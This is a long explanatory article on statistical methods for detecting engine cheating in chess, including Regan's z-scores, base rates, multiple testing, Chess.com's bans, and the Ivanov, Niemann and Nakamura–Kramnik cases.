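Regan estimates that FIDE's prize-giving events now produce nearly 100,000 player results a year. If every player were honest, about 620 of those results would exceed a z-score of 2.50, three would exceed 4.00 and one would exceed 4.25. A result above 5.00 would occur about once every 35 years.

Regan proposed the threshold of 5.00 with this problem in mind. *Littlewood's Law* (Regan, 2013) starts from the mathematician John Littlewood's remark that everyone witnesses a million-to-one event about once a month, because so much happens. Regan counted about 1,000 player performances a week in the main public collection of games. At that rate, an honest player would reach 5.00 by chance about once in 60 years, so he called it a "60-year flood". The number of results he counts has nearly doubled since, so this would now happen about twice as often.

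The number of players does not by itself change the odds that a particular score came from a cheat. Among 100,000 results there should be ten cheats, of whom the test catches five, and it should wrongly flag 0.03 honest players, which gives the same 170 to 1 as before. The number of players matters when people forget the base rate. Anyone who treats a score that an honest player has a one in 31,574 chance of getting as near-certain proof of guilt is ignoring the three honest players who will get one this year.

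Repeated testing also raises the chance that an honest player will produce a suspicious result. Regan describes a professional who has played 150 tournaments in 25 years. Even if that player never cheated, there is a 78% chance that at least one of those tournaments will look like a one-in-100 performance. An honest player has only about one chance in 620 of passing the 4.25 threshold at least once in 150 events, and one in 23,000 of passing 5.00.

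Those figures assume one test per event. FIDE's rules allow a finding from a single game, a series of games or several tournaments, so an investigator has some choice over which games to test. Fifty games in a row contain 1,275 different unbroken runs of one or more games. Choosing among them makes a false positive more likely than testing one run fixed in advance, though not 1,275 times more likely, because the runs overlap. Some sequential tests keep their false positive rate however often an investigator checks the results, but Regan's z-score is not one of them.

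Regan uses marbles to explain the effect of choosing which games to test after they have been played. Drawing one exceptionally shiny marble from a bag of 100 is lucky, but if you spill the whole bag onto a white carpet, you will notice the shiniest marble first. A low-rated player who does very well in a tournament is like the marble you notice on the carpet. Good results go with good moves, so the performance people talk about is quite likely to have the highest z-score. If the test gives such a player 2.50, Regan advises doing "absolutely nothing". A score of that size should count only if something other than the results or the moves, such as an arbiter's observation, drew attention to the player.

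Even then, the observation has to be relevant. In one of Regan's cases, a player with a z-score of 3.29 wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather. Chance produces a 3.29 about once in 2,000 performances. If ten honest players a year dress like that, the combination will arise innocently about once in 200 years. But an official who keeps a list of ten such oddities will be wrong about once in 20 years. Green sneakers may be rarer than sweaters in June, yet have nothing to do with cheating, and Regan would not count them at all. (In the sweater case, a sharper version of the model and more games eventually took the score above 6.)

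### Honest games that look like an engine's

Cheating with an engine at the board was very hard before 2005, so older games can be used to check for false positives without trusting a model. In *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*, Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015) searched such games for ones that an engine comparison could easily misclassify. According to *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), a chess blogger's account of their study, the researchers ran 70,000 games from before 1950 and 50,000 from 1950 to 2005 through Stockfish at a shallow depth. They then analysed the most suspicious ones more deeply, until 250 games were left.

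They scored each game with two measures defined in the University of Kent's *A UCI-based Chess Game Analyser*. The coincidence value is the share of a player's moves, after the known opening, that the engine rates as highly as its own first choice. The average error is the mean loss in centipawns. Neither measure adjusts for the player's rating or the difficulty of the positions.

In New York in 1889, Max Weiss followed the engine's evaluation for 26 moves in a row after leaving known theory. If he had a 50% chance of doing so on each move, a run that long would happen about once in 67 million attempts. If the positions were so clear that a player of his strength would find an equally good move 80% of the time, it would happen about once in 330. Paul Morphy followed the engine's evaluation for ten moves in a row in an 1857 game.

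Oxera's *Computer move?*, an article by an economics consultancy, reports that at least 92 of the players in these 120,000 games would have come under suspicion. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro got this figure using their own measures, not Regan's method as Oxera says, so it is not a false positive rate for FIDE's test. The figure is also not large. With two players in each game, it is about one in 2,600 scores, and chance alone puts that proportion of honest scores above a z-score of 3.4.

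Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that it is generally unsafe to treat the moves of a single game as prima facie evidence. FIDE's rules do allow a presumption from one game, but the threshold is very hard to reach. In the coin model, a 2100 player would have to match the engine on 29 moves out of 30. Their warning is more useful against informal accusations. In 2009 Shakhriyar Mamedyarov accused Igor Kurnosov of cheating because his moves matched the engine Rybka's choices. According to the blogger, Kurnosov had played only six perfect moves, too few for the Kent researchers' method to flag, and the FIDE Ethics Commission sanctioned Mamedyarov.

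The researchers also found that the figures change with search depth and, if the engine uses several processor threads, can differ between two runs with identical settings. An accuser who tries several settings and publishes the worst figure has run several tests and reported only one. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) still cites their paper for the effects of selection and multiple testing.

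### Bans at the scale of a website

Regan's count of 100,000 results a year is far fewer than the 2.6 billion games people played on Chess.com in the first quarter of 2026. *The Board Report* (2026), the site's quarterly summary, gives 412,200 account closures for cheating in those three months, including 40 of players with chess titles. *Fair Play Update* (2026) gives 152,000 closures for January, or 0.52% of active users, including 11 titled players. The March *Fair Play Update* (2026) gives 130,000, including 18 titled players.

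Software makes about nine in ten of these decisions without human review. *Titled Review Process Explained*, an undated Chess.com page, describes automatic bans as the clearest cases and outlines a slower procedure for titled players, who can play extremely well without help. Eight analysts, all titled players or experts in statistics, review these cases, and Chess.com closes the account only if they all agree. In the most prominent cases, some of the analysts must present the strongest arguments on each side. Requiring unanimity should prevent some errors, but the analysts work from the same reports, so it should prevent fewer than eight separate investigations would.

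The monthly updates, the quarterly summary and the page on titled review give no figure for appeals, reversals or wrongful closures. Chess.com does not publish its detection method either, so outsiders cannot work out the error rate. Even a low error rate matters because the site is so large. If 152,000 accounts are 0.52% of active users, the site had about 29 million of them in January. A test with FIDE's online threshold, run once a month on each, would wrongly flag about 300 people a month. A test with a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 2,900, which is only 2% of closures. The company could therefore think the second test was very accurate while it banned tens of thousands of honest people a year.

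### How common is cheating?

Every estimate so far has depended on a base rate of cheating. Regan says the most commonly quoted figure for in-person chess is one in 10,000, and that it is consistent with his experience and data, so it is closer to an expert's judgment than to a measurement. The rate at which organisers catch cheats is no substitute, because it leaves out those they miss.

An organiser can sometimes estimate the odds that a high scorer cheated without knowing the base rate. The odds depend on the base rate multiplied by the detection rate, and this product is the share of players who both cheat and pass the threshold. The organiser can estimate that share by counting the high scores and subtracting the number expected by chance. If 100,000 results include five scores above 5.00 and chance accounts for 0.03, the odds are about 170 to 1, whatever the two rates are separately.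 The method fails if something other than cheating, such as outdated ratings, produces the extra high scores.

Chess.com applied the same idea to game results in *Estimating Cheating Rates in Titled Tuesday* (2024), a study of its regular online blitz tournament for titled players. The company first trained a model to predict wins, draws and losses from the players' ratings and a few other facts. It then simulated each tournament thousands of times, using each player's actual opponents, and calculated a range covering at least 95% of the player's simulated scores. Anyone who scored above this range was an "overperformer". The estimated cheating rate is the number of overperformers minus the number expected by chance, divided by the number of participants.

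One tournament on 18 July 2023 had 438 participants. Hikaru Nakamura, the event's most successful player, scored 10 out of 11, but his range went up to 10.5, so he did not count as an overperformer. Eight other players did, three more than the expected five, which gives an estimated cheating rate of 0.68%. However, eight or more players overperformed by chance in 17% of the simulations, so the estimate for any single tournament is very noisy.

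Chess.com repeated this for tournaments between November 2020 and March 2024. Slightly under two-thirds had an estimated rate above zero, and 99% were below 2%. If nobody had cheated, about half should be above zero, so either some players were cheating or the model was slightly off. Estimates rose when Chess.com grouped 10 or 20 consecutive tournaments, which would make sense if some people cheat only occasionally, but the vast majority were still below 2%.

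These estimates are probably too low. A cheat who stays within the range adds nothing to the surplus, and one who has cheated for years may have a rating that makes the results look normal. Chess.com's account closures also suggest that the estimates are low. Of 4,340 players who took part in the year to 19 March 2024, 674 overperformed at least once, and Chess.com closed the accounts of 3.6% of them for cheating in the event. It closed 0.7% of the other 3,666. That is about 24 players in the first group and 26 in the second, so roughly half of the cheats it caught never overperformed. Chess.com finds it reassuring that it closed 1.1% of participants' accounts overall, close to its estimated rate, but the closures cover a whole year and the estimate covers a single tournament.

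Regan made a separate check in April 2024, after the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and others alleged regular cheating in the event. In *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions* he measured the quality of the lower-rated player's moves in each game instead of using the result. If a substantial share of these players were cheating, their average on his coin scale should be clearly above 50, but every average he calculated was below 50.

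This is good evidence against mass cheating. If a fifth of the underdogs cheated and each gained 15 points, the average would rise by 3 points. If only 2% cheated, it would rise by 0.3, and Regan's assumptions could easily hide a change that small. For example, he lowered every rating by 60 points to allow for the event's faster clock. By his own figures for matching rates, that adjustment alone moves the expected score by nearly one point. He also notes that the index may penalise losers, and underdogs lose more often than they win. His check therefore cannot distinguish a base rate of 2% from one of 0.5%. At FIDE's online threshold, with half of all cheats caught, the odds that a flagged player cheated would be 950 to 1 at the higher rate and 235 to 1 at the lower.

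## What did engine-matching evidence show in the Ivanov and Niemann cases?

Statistical evidence alone has rarely decided a real cheating case. FIDE's managing director, Dana Reizniece-Ozola, told TIME in 2022 that the federation had never penalised a player for cheating based only on statistics. In 2012, the moves of Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian amateur, were strong evidence of engine help, but there was almost no other evidence. Ten years later, much of the chess world suspected Hans Niemann, a young American grandmaster, of cheating. His moves in person looked normal, and the evidence that he had cheated online came partly from website logs and an alleged confession.

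### Ivanov's nine games at Zadar

Ivanov, a 25-year-old programmer with no chess title, entered the Zadar Open in Croatia in December 2012 with a rating of 2227. According to ChessBase's *Cheating suspicion at the Zadar Open in Croatia* (2013), he scored 6 points out of 9 and beat four grandmasters. His opponents' ratings averaged 2572. By the Elo formula, a 2227 player should score about 1.1 points in nine games against them, and a player would need a rating of about 2700 to be expected to score 6.

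Organisers searched Ivanov after the eighth round. He took off his shirt, and they emptied his pockets and examined his pen, but found nothing. They had stopped the live broadcast for that round, and he lost, which some people took as a sign that an accomplice had been following his games online. But Ivanov was rated 2227 and his opponent 2600, so he would probably have lost whether or not he had been cheating. The loss is evidence only against the idea that he had suddenly become a 2700 player, since a player of that strength would expect to score about 64% against that opponent. In the last round he beat a grandmaster rated 2626, and reports conflict on whether extra precautions still applied.

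Regan sent his analysis to the Association of Chess Professionals, a players' organisation, in a report that the University at Buffalo (2013) hosts on its website. After the usual exclusions Ivanov had 258 moves, and 69.0% of them were the first choice of the engine Rybka 3. How surprising that is depends on how strong he really was, so Regan tried three ratings:

| Assumed rating | Expected matches | z-score, reduced for dependence |
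|---|---|---|
| 2233 | 51.9% | 5.09 |
| 2339 | 53.2% | 4.72 |
| 2709 | 58.5% | 3.21 |

Ivanov's official result was 4.72, which uses a rating close to the 2342 he held after the tournament. That favours him, because the new rating already includes the points he gained at Zadar. FIDE's present threshold of 5.00 falls between the scores for 2233 and 2339, so today the presumption of cheating would depend on which rating the investigators used. The score for 2709 probably matters more. An outdated rating explains many high scores among improving players, but Ivanov's play would have been a 1-in-1,500 event even for a player rated 2709.

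By the engine's evaluation, Ivanov also lost only 7.95 pawns through errors in the nine games, when a 2300 player would have lost about 21.5 in the same positions. His IPR, the rating implied by the quality of his moves, was 3061 excluding known opening moves. Regan's 2013 blog post *The Crown Game Affair* gives a range of 3089 to 3258, depending on which games and moves are counted. The higher figures leave out the games that may have had extra security, or the late moves of long games. Such exclusions are reasonable if Ivanov was cheating, but they assume part of what an investigator has to prove, so 3061 is the safer figure. Even that is extraordinary, as Kramnik had passed 3000 in two events since January 2010 and Carlsen in none. Kasparov's 3042 in 1984 came from a run of quiet draws, while Ivanov drew only two games and played sharp, tactical chess.

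Valeri Lilov, a Bulgarian master who tested the games less carefully than Regan, claimed that 98% of Ivanov's moves matched the engine Houdini 2. Regan ran Houdini 3 and found that 91.6% of the moves were among its top three choices, though a 2700 player would be expected to reach 85.9% in those positions. Counting only first choices, Ivanov matched Houdini 64.1% of the time, against an expected 52.2%, for a provisional z-score of 3.51. Many amateur accusers look for an unbroken run of engine moves, but Regan's result did not depend on one, and in one game Ivanov went ten moves in a row without playing Houdini's first choice.

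Regan also used a quicker analysis to check the result against his collection of more than 34,000 tournament performances. Ivanov's matching rate in that analysis was 68.8%, the sixth highest among 5,352 performances in open tournaments. The grandmaster Le Quang Liem had a higher rate at the 2012 Aeroflot Open, where he lost more games than he won and nobody accused him. The best moves in Liem's positions were more obvious, so the model predicted more matches for him and gave him a lower z-score.

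### Is a million to one enough?

An honest player has about a 1 in 850,000 chance of scoring 4.72 or higher. But people had tested Ivanov because he did so well, and at Zadar there was no evidence against him apart from his games. Regan usually requires such independent evidence.

He argued that odds this long were different, because chance would produce a 1-in-a-million deviation only about once in 20 years of published games. In a letter to FIDE that the University at Buffalo (2014) also hosts, he said he had privately planned to speak up only if one player scored 3.35 or more twice in close succession. Two such scores combine to about 4.74, and Ivanov had nearly reached that figure in a single event.

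This was a good reason to investigate, but it was probably not enough to convict. Under the assumptions that gave odds of 40 to 1 for Tetimov's 4.71, the odds for Ivanov are almost the same, which is a probability of just under 98%. FIDE and Regan look for at least 99%. Regan asked who should run such tests and when, if ever, their results should count as primary evidence, but he did not ask for a conviction.

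### Weaker statistics, stronger suspicion

Ivanov's later events produced lower scores, but selection was less of a problem because investigators were already watching him. His six games at the Veliko Tarnovo Open in May 2013 scored near 3.00. Combining that with the earlier 4.72 as independent scores gives about 5.5. His October event at Blagoevgrad and his December event at Navalmoral de la Mata in Spain each scored just above 2.00 on one of Regan's two tests. Only three of his five games from Navalmoral were available.

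At Blagoevgrad, Ivanov forfeited his game against the grandmaster Maxim Dlugy after refusing to take off his shoes for inspection. He announced his retirement within days, then returned at Navalmoral, where organisers examined his shoes and found nothing unusual. *Official Statement on the Ivanov Story* (Doggers) reprints the organisers' account of what followed. After the fifth round, another player grabbed a bump on Ivanov's back through his clothes and said it felt like an MP3 player. The next day the tournament director, a retired policeman, searched Ivanov with his consent and felt something odd near his left armpit. Ivanov pulled away, and a shirt button came undone, revealing a strap across his chest. He refused to continue the search and left the tournament.

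Nobody recovered a device. *Ivanov Again Suspended by Bulgarian Chess Federation*, a Chess.com news report, states that the organisers found a device with wires on Ivanov's back, but their own statement mentions only an object under his clothes and a strap.

The Bulgarian federation's actions against Ivanov were only partly about cheating. Its first ban, for four months in 2013, was for insulting remarks about other players, as ChessBase reported at the time. ChessBase's *Ivanov misses BCF anti-cheating test* reports that he then missed a test the federation had arranged and lost a lawsuit over the ban. About forty Bulgarian players signed a pledge not to play in tournaments with him.

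In December 2013, FIDE (2013) published a letter in which the Bulgarian Chess Federation said it had excluded Ivanov on 8 December, though the Chess.com report described a four-month suspension. FIDE said it would take the case to its Ethics Commission. According to TIME, Ivanov has always denied cheating.

Regan's 2014 letter argues convincingly that the observations and the statistics strengthen each other. A refused search is weak evidence by itself, because an honest player may resent being searched, but it is much harder to dismiss when the player's play would have been a 1-in-1,500 event for a 2700 player. The strap and the object under Ivanov's clothes also suggest how he might have received moves, which the games alone cannot show.

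### Niemann and the 100% games

Niemann was 19 when he beat Carlsen with the black pieces at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis on 4 September 2022. Carlsen withdrew the next day and later wrote that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Niemann had said publicly that he cheated online when he was 12, and again at 16 in what he called random games. He denied cheating in person or while streaming, and said he had not cheated for prize money except in the episode at 12.

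The engine correlation from ChessBase's "Let's Check" tool spread faster than any other statistic. *The Hans Niemann case* (Carta, 2022) traces it to a Chess.com user called Gambit-Man, who ran the tool on more than 400 of Niemann's games. Yosha Iglesias, a master with a popular channel, then made a video about ten games with a correlation of 100% and another 23 at 90% or more. She claimed that no other player had as many games at 100%.

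Let's Check counts a move as a match if it was the first choice of any engine that people have run on the game, whereas Regan's test fixes one engine in advance. Each additional engine can only add matches, so the correlation for a suspicious game is likely to rise as more people analyse it.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a strong player's moves match one engine 57% of the time, and each further engine matches a tenth of the moves that the earlier ones missed. Adding ten engines raises the correlation to 85%. If the tool counts 20 moves per game, the player's chance of a perfect game rises from 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 26, so an honest player would have about 15 perfect games in 400.

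A perfect score is even easier to get in a short game, because the tool leaves out known opening moves and few others remain. Wesley So had a 100% game at the same Sinquefield Cup, but only 8 of its 28 moves counted. In the invented example, the chance of a perfect score over eight moves is 27% with the extra engines. Five of Niemann's ten perfect games lasted fewer than 32 moves. The longest, a 45-move win over Cristhian Camilo Rios, contains several inaccuracies according to Stockfish, and Carta could not establish which engines' choices they had matched. He notes that someone could also have tampered with the tool's data.

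Famous players also have high engine correlations. Levon Aronian had three games above 90% and two more above 80% at the Sinquefield Cup, though he had a poor tournament. Niemann's correlation in his win over Carlsen was 68%. ChessBase warns that high values do not show cheating, because strong players reach them in tactically simple games, and that "only low values say anything". But in its 2013 article on Zadar, the company suggested that readers use the tool to look for suspicious correlations in Ivanov's games.

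Another popular analysis, by the Brazilian streamer Rafael Leite, pointed in the opposite direction. Leite found that Niemann lost 25 centipawns per move on average, which is typical of a player rated about 2550, although his rating was nearly 2700. He suggested that cheating explained the gap. Carta replies that cheating can't be the cause, because copying an engine would reduce the average loss. That conclusion is too strong, because a few engine moves at decisive moments could win games while barely changing the average.

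His other explanation is better. Leite's average covers three years in which Niemann's rating rose from about 2460 to 2690, so it should be compared with a rating from the middle of that rise. Niemann also kept scoring more than his rating predicted. In the 369 games that Carta examined, he scored 68% against an expected 61% in the first third, and 66% against 64% in the last. His rating was probably behind his strength but catching up.

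### Regan's analysis of the games in person

Regan monitored the Sinquefield Cup every day and found nothing amiss, according to *Cheating at Chess*, a 2022 post on the blog he co-writes. He then analysed all Niemann's games from the previous two years and told ChessBase (2022) that there was no reason to suspect him of cheating. Some results were good and some bad, with the spread expected of an honest player. At the Capablanca Memorial in Cuba, a win that accusers had emphasised, Regan found that Niemann's accuracy was almost exactly what his rating predicted and that his opponents had played below theirs.

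Others had compared events that broadcast their games live with events that did not, on the theory that an accomplice needs the broadcast. Regan did not separate the two kinds of event, but said that his data, if anything, leaned towards broadcast games, where cheating should have been easier. He told TIME that he was not exonerating Niemann. His clean result, like any from this test, is good evidence against heavy engine use but weak evidence against an occasional hint.

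The two-year period Regan examined began in September 2020, just after the last online games in which Chess.com believes Niemann cheated, so his finding of normal play does not conflict with the accusations about 2015 to 2020. Regan largely endorsed Chess.com's conclusions about those years. Niemann's lawsuit cited Regan's work in a way that suggested he disagreed with Chess.com, but Regan told TIME that this "overstretched" his statements.

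### Chess.com's case about the online games

According to Chess.com's *Hans Niemann Report*, published in October 2022, Niemann had "likely cheated" in more than 100 online games. The 11 events and matches it lists add up to 112 games and include prize events in 2015, 2017 and 2020. Niemann was already 17 in some of the games and was streaming during 25 of them. If the list is right, his public account was wrong about prize money, streaming and his age at the time.

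Chess.com rates a player's accuracy with a "Strength Score" from 0 to 150. An engine typically scores above 125, and 100 is about the most that people manage over several games. Niemann scored between 63 and 86 in the disputed events, well within human reach, so the company had to argue that these scores were too good for him and that he was getting help only some of the time. Its report gives no scores for his honest online games, so readers can't check how much better he played in the disputed events. Chess.com also relied on records of when he switched to another window. It told him in a letter that he played much better while doing so, but it did not publish the figures.

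The alleged confession came in a private call in August 2020, after Chess.com closed Niemann's account. Danny Rensch, the company's chief chess officer, says Niemann admitted cheating and explained that a higher rating would attract more viewers to his streams. Niemann never sent the written admission the company asked for, but the report reproduces later messages in which, according to Chess.com, he acknowledged the ban and the reasons for it.

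Chess.com was not a neutral investigator, because its report defended its own decision on 5 September, the day Carlsen withdrew, to remove Niemann from the site and from a million-dollar tournament. Its documents also differ on some details. Rensch's letter dates the suspect match against Daniel Naroditsky to 28 July 2020, while the report dates it to 11 April. Still, the company had already closed Niemann's account two years earlier, when it had no dispute with him.

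Chess.com was much more cautious about Niemann's in-person games, where it found no concrete statistical evidence of cheating. Among 13 leading young players, his Strength Score in 2022 ranked sixth, and he had one of the lowest shares of nearly perfect games. But the company stressed how fast he had risen and that he became a grandmaster at 17, later than 12 other young players in the world's top 50. Carta calls this comparison cherry-picking because Evgeny Tomashevsky and Radoslaw Wojtaszek, whose ratings were similar to Niemann's, became grandmasters at 18.

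The report also compares play before and after the Sinquefield Cup organisers delayed the broadcast by 15 minutes. Niemann's Strength Score fell from 97.2 in the first three rounds to 86.3 in the other six, the largest drop in the field. But Alireza Firouzja's rose by 12.7, so changes of that size can happen for other reasons, and Chess.com draws no conclusion from the drop. Both the drop and Ivanov's loss with the broadcast off seem less telling when compared with what would normally happen.

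### What FIDE decided

FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* reports that a panel of its Fair Play Commission found no evidence of cheating in the Sinquefield Cup or in Niemann's other in-person tournaments over three years. The panel relied heavily on Regan's analysis of the Sinquefield games and 13 other events. Two anonymous elite grandmasters also reviewed games and thought them normal for a grandmaster, although one found some "somewhat suspect". The organisers had seen nothing suspicious in Niemann's behaviour.

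According to FIDE's decision, as quoted by TarjeiJS in the Chess.com article *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*, Regan's separate analysis found cheating in 32 to 55 online games, or 29% to 49% of the games on Chess.com's list. Chess.com's count may be higher partly because it also used window-switching data and manual reviews, which Regan's model does not use. Both estimates contradict Niemann's account. The commission noted that he had cheated in rated games, some of them from 2017, when he was 13, and August 2020, when he was 17.

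In December 2023, FIDE's ethics commission published its ruling on Carlsen. It cleared him of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation, because Niemann's admissions and the Chess.com report gave him reasonable grounds for suspicion, but fined him €10,000 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason. Carlsen had told the commission that he had "some concrete evidence" to provide once the American litigation ended, but he never supplied it. The commission accepted his argument that statistics are very unlikely to catch a top grandmaster who cheats on a single move (Schulz, 2023, *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*).

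In October 2022 Niemann sued Carlsen, Carlsen's company, Chess.com, Rensch and Hikaru Nakamura, seeking at least $100 million for defamation and an unlawful boycott, among other claims. The court dismissed part of the suit in June 2023, and the parties settled in August before any court had resolved the dispute.

### A large effect and a possible small one

Ivanov's case was easier to test because so much of his play was unusual for a player of his strength. He matched the engine's moves about 41 more times than a 2300 player would have in the same positions. Producing that many extra matches by copying Rybka's first choices in typical positions would take about 87 copied moves, or nearly ten a game. It would take more if he used another engine.

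If a 2700 player instead took one engine move in each of nine games and faced the same positions, the player would gain about four matches. That is less than half a standard deviation, and Regan's test would almost certainly not detect it. Niemann was therefore likely to get a clean result whether he played honestly in person or had a rare hint. The test can detect strong players who take more help. In a comment on the 2022 blog post, Regan wrote that an early version of his model gave Feller, rated about 2650, a score well above 2.50 from 71 moves in four games.

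The evidence beyond the moves also had different weaknesses in the two cases. Ivanov's refusals and the object under his clothes bore directly on cheating at the board, but they came months after the games that had produced the extreme score. Niemann admitted to cheating at home, where a player needs only a second window on the computer, but in St Louis he would have needed to get a signal past the organisers' security checks. His online record makes in-person cheating more likely than for a player with no such history, but nobody has measured how much more likely, so his admissions cannot be turned into odds about the game against Carlsen.

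## Can a long winning streak be evidence of cheating?

A long winning streak can be evidence of cheating, but usually very weak evidence. Strong players who play thousands of games will have some very long streaks without any help, and anyone who searches their records for such streaks will find them. From late 2023, the best-known accuser in online chess was the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who argued largely from results, such as how much a player scored against opponents of a given rating.

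### Nakamura's 46 games

In November 2023 Hikaru Nakamura played 46 blitz games on Chess.com, winning 45 and drawing one. Kramnik suggested on his blog that Nakamura might have cheated, and showed a table of the results in an interview. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) reports that Nakamura was rated 3300 and his opponents averaged 2933, but his performance rating was 3627. A performance rating is the rating at which a player's results would be exactly as expected.

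Performance ratings are unstable when the score is nearly perfect. By the Elo formula, 45.5 out of 46 against that opposition gives about 3717 (Kramnik's table must have used some other method). One more draw in place of a win would lower the rating to about 3594. If Nakamura had won all 46 games, the formula would give no finite rating.

A surprising result also doesn't show how likely the player is to have cheated. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the chance of an honest player getting the result as the chance that the player is honest. Maharaj and colleagues compare Kramnik's argument to the case of Sally Clark, a British solicitor whom a jury wrongly convicted of murdering her two children. The prosecution had put the chance of two natural deaths at 1 in 73 million. That figure assumed that the deaths were independent, but even a correct figure would not have been the probability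 that she was innocent. The jury would still have needed to consider how rarely mothers kill two of their children. A streak counts against a player only if it is much more likely from a cheat than from an honest player, and the base rate of cheating still matters.

### Choosing the streak after seeing it

If a player has a 90% chance of winning each game, the probability of winning 46 particular games in a row is $0.9^{46}$, or about 0.8%. But the player can start a new run after every game they fail to win. Over 1,000 games, the probability of at least one run of 46 wins is 54%, and over 3,500 games it is 94%.

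Nakamura made this objection himself, saying that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Chess.com asked Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, to examine Nakamura's full record on the site, and gave him the results of seven leading players. In *Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, Rosenthal (2024) analysed all 57,421 games that Nakamura played there between January 2014 and July 2024. He says that Chess.com did not pay him and left him free to analyse the data as he wished.

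Rosenthal first checked the Elo formula against the seven players' games and adjusted it slightly to fit. If White's rating is $D$ points above Black's, his model gives White's expected score $S$, the probability of a draw $T$ and White's probability of winning $W$ as

$$S = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(D+14)/390}}, \qquad T = \tfrac{1}{8}\,e^{-(D/400)^2}, \qquad W = S - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

The 14 is White's advantage from moving first. Rosenthal then looked for a "hot hand", a tendency for good results to follow good results. To his surprise, he found practically none in Nakamura's record, so he treated the games as independent. If he missed one, long honest streaks are more common than his model predicts.

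He defined a streak as a run with no losses and at most one draw. Nakamura had 226 streaks of at least 30 games. The longest, 121 games in 2018, was unremarkable, because his opponents had an average rating of 1579 and he had about one chance in nine of doing that well. The 46-game streak Kramnik picked had a probability of about 1 in 830. But 57,421 games contain about 1,248 separate blocks of 46 games. If every block offered the same chance, Nakamura would have had a 78% probability of at least one such streak.

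Two other streaks were much less likely, one of 57 games in 2018 (1 in 9,452) and one of 41 games in 2020 (1 in 11,571). To find out whether these were surprising, Rosenthal simulated Nakamura's whole record 100 times using the players' actual ratings. In 43 of the simulations, the least likely streak had a probability below 1 in 11,571. Nakamura's second-least-likely streak was a little more unusual, but in 18 of the simulations the second-least-likely streak was less likely than his. He also had ten streaks of at least 30 games with a probability below 1 in 500, compared with an average of 9.25 in the simulations.

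This is a convincing answer to the claim that the streak was too unlikely to have happened without cheating. It is much weaker evidence that Nakamura never cheated, and Rosenthal says he was not investigating cheating. A habitual cheat's inflated rating would make the wins look normal, as in Titled Tuesday.

The test would probably also miss a player who used an engine in every game of a single 46-game session. Extrapolation from the simulations suggests that a streak would need a probability below about 1 in 140,000 to stand out from 95% of honest records of this length. Nakamura's expected score in the 46 games was about 40 points, which implies roughly an 84% chance of winning each game under Rosenthal's formulas. His chance of winning all 46 would then be about 1 in 3,600, and he would have needed about 67 wins in a row to stand out.

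### A Bayesian answer and its weak points

Maharaj and colleagues tried to calculate the probability that Nakamura was honest. From the rating gap they took his chance of winning each game to be 89%, so the probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games was

$$46 \times 0.8916^{45} \times 0.1084 \approx 0.0286$$

They took the base rate of cheating from a remark by the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand: "Online, it must be 1 in 10,000." They also assumed that a cheat would certainly produce the streak, which favours the accuser. The odds that Nakamura was honest are then $10{,}000 \times 0.0286 = 286$ to 1, a probability of about 99.65%.

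Anand's figure is an impression, and he may have meant games rather than players. With a base rate of 1 in 500, which Maharaj and colleagues also tried, the probability of honesty falls to 93.5%. With Regan's estimate of 1 in 50 for online chess, it would be 58%, although a famous player with a reputation to lose is probably less likely to cheat than the average account holder.

The 2.86% is also doubtful, because it is 24 times Rosenthal's figure. Maharaj and colleagues treated the expected score of 89% as the chance of winning, though part of it comes from draws. For the one game Nakamura didn't win, they also included the chance of a loss, although he drew it. If we use Rosenthal's 1 in 830 in their calculation, the probability that he was honest is 92% with Anand's base rate and 38% with a base rate of 1 in 500.

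These lower figures are unfair to Nakamura because the calculation treats the 46 games as if Kramnik had named them before they were played. Maharaj and colleagues reject Nakamura's objection about cherry-picking by appealing to the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, so an analyst's reasons for stopping data collection are irrelevant. They are right about stopping, but that doesn't justify Kramnik's table leaving out games that Nakamura had already played.

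A Bayesian can account for the selection through the base rate. Suppose Nakamura is accused of cheating in one block of 46 games. Before looking at the results, the accuser has no reason to prefer any of the 1,248 blocks and must divide the initial suspicion among them. The streak then multiplies the odds for its block by at most 830, which leaves slightly less suspicion of those 46 games than the accuser started with for the whole record. Nakamura's objection was therefore sound, and it is a stronger defence than Anand's base rate.

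Some of Nakamura's defenders were also overconfident. The grandmaster Ben Finegold tweeted that there was a 0% chance Nakamura had cheated. Maharaj and colleagues point out that no evidence could change the mind of someone who starts from a probability of exactly zero.

### The accusations reach FIDE

Kramnik later published statistics about many other players. He focused on Titled Tuesday, a Chess.com event where the company had estimated a cheating rate below 2%, and called it "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he posted a list of twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays" and added "Enjoy". In late 2025 FIDE's Management Board and its Fair Play Commission each filed a complaint about his posts, and a three-member chamber of the ethics commission heard both complaints together.

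The chamber's reasons are in FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025*, dated 3 July 2026. The Fair Play Commission had consulted the grandmaster and economist David Smerdon, the ratings analyst Jeff Sonas and Regan, and used Rosenthal's work. It identified winning streaks, accuracy and performance ratings as the main statistics in Kramnik's posts.

The experts agreed that Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal human play. Regan and Sonas also rejected Kramnik's criticisms of Rosenthal's analysis. Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks "entirely consistent with normal statistical variations". Testing fifty players helps because an accuser can choose both the player and the games after seeing the results.

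The experts considered accuracy and performance ratings unreliable as proof of misconduct. Accuracy, for example, depends heavily on the difficulty of the positions. Regan's analysis found no evidence of cheating by Nakamura or the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky in their Titled Tuesday games.

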